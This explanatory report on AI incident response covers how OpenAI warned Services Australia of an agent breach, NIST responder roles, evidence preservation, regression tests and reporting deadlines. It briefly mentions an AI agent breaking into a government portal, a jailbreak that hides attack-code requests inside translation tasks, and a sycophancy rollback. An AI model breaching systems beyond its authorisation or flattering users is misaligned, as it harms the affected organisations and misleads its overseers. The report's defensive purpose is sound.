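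Services Australia could have begun checking its portal with only a date, an address and a description of the method. OpenAI understandably wanted to check the facts, since a wrong or vague warning can waste a security team's time. But a first message can state what the sender doesn't yet know, as the EU's first reports do.

Where the email was sent added to the delay. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current incident-response guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It advises organisations to follow set procedures for whom to tell and when, and to monitor outside reports carefully. A phone call to Services Australia's security chief, or a copy to Australia's national cybersecurity office, would probably have got a response the same day. Services Australia could also have checked its inbox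 more than once a day.

If the victim had been a European agency and the breach had counted as serious, a signatory of the Code that knew by August 12 would have had to tell the AI Office by August 17. The Code's reporting rules don't require the signatory to tell the victim, but other laws or contracts may. The two state laws probably wouldn't have applied to a similar breach in California or New York, because this breach involved no deaths or injuries and apparently nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI supports.

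OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), this review covers agents' tests going back to November 2025, and OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and keep them updated.

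### Who does what during an incident

Nelson and colleagues wrote their guide for cybersecurity incidents of every kind, but most of the roles carry over to a language model:

- Leaders oversee the response and may have the final say on drastic steps, such as withdrawing the model.
- Incident handlers confirm that an incident has happened, collect evidence, limit the damage and look for the cause. One of them can serve as the incident lead.
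- Engineers change the filter, the serving code or the model.
- Lawyers work out which reports are due and whether staff may read users' conversations.
- Press staff answer the media, who sometimes learn of an incident before the company is ready to announce it.
- The owners of the affected product advise on what to restore first.

The operator's written policy should also specify who is authorized to shut systems down. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a dangerous fault at 3 a.m. may spend hours looking for someone who can approve withdrawing the model. If a model also runs on other companies' clouds, the contracts should state whether those companies can disable it themselves.

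Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each containment measure may last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent fix. An operator could do the same for filters by setting a date for restoring any threshold that engineers lower in a hurry. Otherwise, the extra false positives could continue for months because nobody remembers why the threshold changed.

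### What to preserve

The NIST guide recommends recording what the responders do, collecting data about the incident, and protecting both from tampering and unauthorised access. It doesn't list the records to keep for language models. The EU Code provides part of that list by requiring the root-cause analysis to cover the model's inputs and outputs and any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. The table adds the records that an operator would need to reproduce a fault.

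| Record | What it can establish later |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, including a copy of its weights | Whether the fault comes from the model and whether a fix removes it |
| The system prompt and settings in use at the time | Whether the instructions caused the fault or made it worse |
| The filter's version, thresholds, scores and actions | Whether the filter missed the harm, stopped it too late or wasn't running |
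| The platform, group of servers and type of chip for each request | Which users the fault affected |
| The affected conversations, or the agent's actions | What harm occurred and whom to warn |
| The responders' decisions, with times | When the operator knew enough for a reporting deadline to begin |

Engineers should save these records before they change anything. If they restore an old system prompt and overwrite the faulty one, they may never reproduce the fault. For large files such as weights, they can separately store a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the file changes, its hash will no longer match the stored one.

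Conversations are the hardest records to handle because they may contain medical details, trade secrets or confessions. Deleting them quickly protects users but can destroy evidence. For example, Anthropic has a 30-day limit on keeping Fable 5 conversations, so if a customer's agent broke into a portal and nobody noticed for 54 days, the conversation would probably be gone. OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach because it still had records of its own internal runs, which raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations.

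The Code asks companies to keep documentation of relevant incident information for at least five years, subject to other EU law, but this doesn't require them to keep every conversation that long. When an incident begins, an operator can suspend deletion for only the affected conversations and a small comparison sample. It can replace names with codes, limit access to the investigators and log each time someone reads a conversation. Filter scores and version numbers reveal much less about users, so the operator can keep them for longer. These may be the only records it has for customers whose conversations it doesn't store.

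### Turning the incident into a test and an alert

In NIST's older model, the review came after recovery. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing many lessons as soon as they are identified. For example, if responders discover on the first day that an alert was switched off, they should turn it back on right away rather than wait for the postmortem.

The review should also check whether the same fault has occurred elsewhere. The NIST guide warns that responders who examine only the known target may underestimate an incident and let it continue on other targets. For example, OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack uncovered the Medicare breach.

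If a researcher reports a jailbreak that hides requests for attack code inside documents to be translated, the operator can add the researcher's prompts, and variations on them, to the tests that every new model, system prompt and filter must pass before launch. OpenAI promised to do the same for sycophancy after the GPT-4o rollback. The test set needs to be fairly large. If a later update let the jailbreak succeed on 5% of attempts, a test with 20 independent attempts would miss it 36% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for 100 attempts.

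The same incident can supply training examples for the classifier. Engineers should first set some variations aside for the test, because a classifier trained on the test prompts may pass by memorising them. Close paraphrases of one prompt should all go into the same set. The training data also needs harmless examples, in this case requests to translate ordinary technical manuals.

A filter outage should trigger an alert. A filter that flags 5,000 exchanges a day normally flags about 35 every ten minutes, so ten minutes with no flags would almost certainly mean it had stopped working. Counting exchanges that have no filter score is a better check, because it can also detect an outage on only a few servers.

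Some lessons concern people more than software. Anthropic, for example, decided to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. If a review finds that nobody knew whom to call, the operator can write a playbook, a list of steps for a particular kind of incident, and rehearse it. In a useful rehearsal, the team receives a fictional report on a Friday evening and has to find the right logs, get approval for a withdrawal and draft a notice to the regulator. Timing each step would show whether the team could meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

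### What safety frameworks promise

California requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. New York lists the same subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Neither law specifies how quickly a developer must patch a filter or roll back a model, or who must make the decision.

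Developers therefore have a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promises to contain every critical incident within 24 hours violates its own framework if containment takes 30, and in New York it could face a penalty. If it promises only to respond "promptly", a violation is much harder to prove. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements, and New York's new office has the power to make rules.

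Companies' other public promises have similar gaps. Anthropic promises to act on the worst jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but sets no time limit for confirming it. OpenAI's promise to notify affected parties immediately has the same weakness if "immediately" means after it has established the facts, which it was waiting to do in the Medicare case. New York's reporting rule avoids this problem because the deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. A developer could use the same starting point for warning victims and say who will warn them, for example by promising that its head of security will phone the affected organisation within 24 hours.
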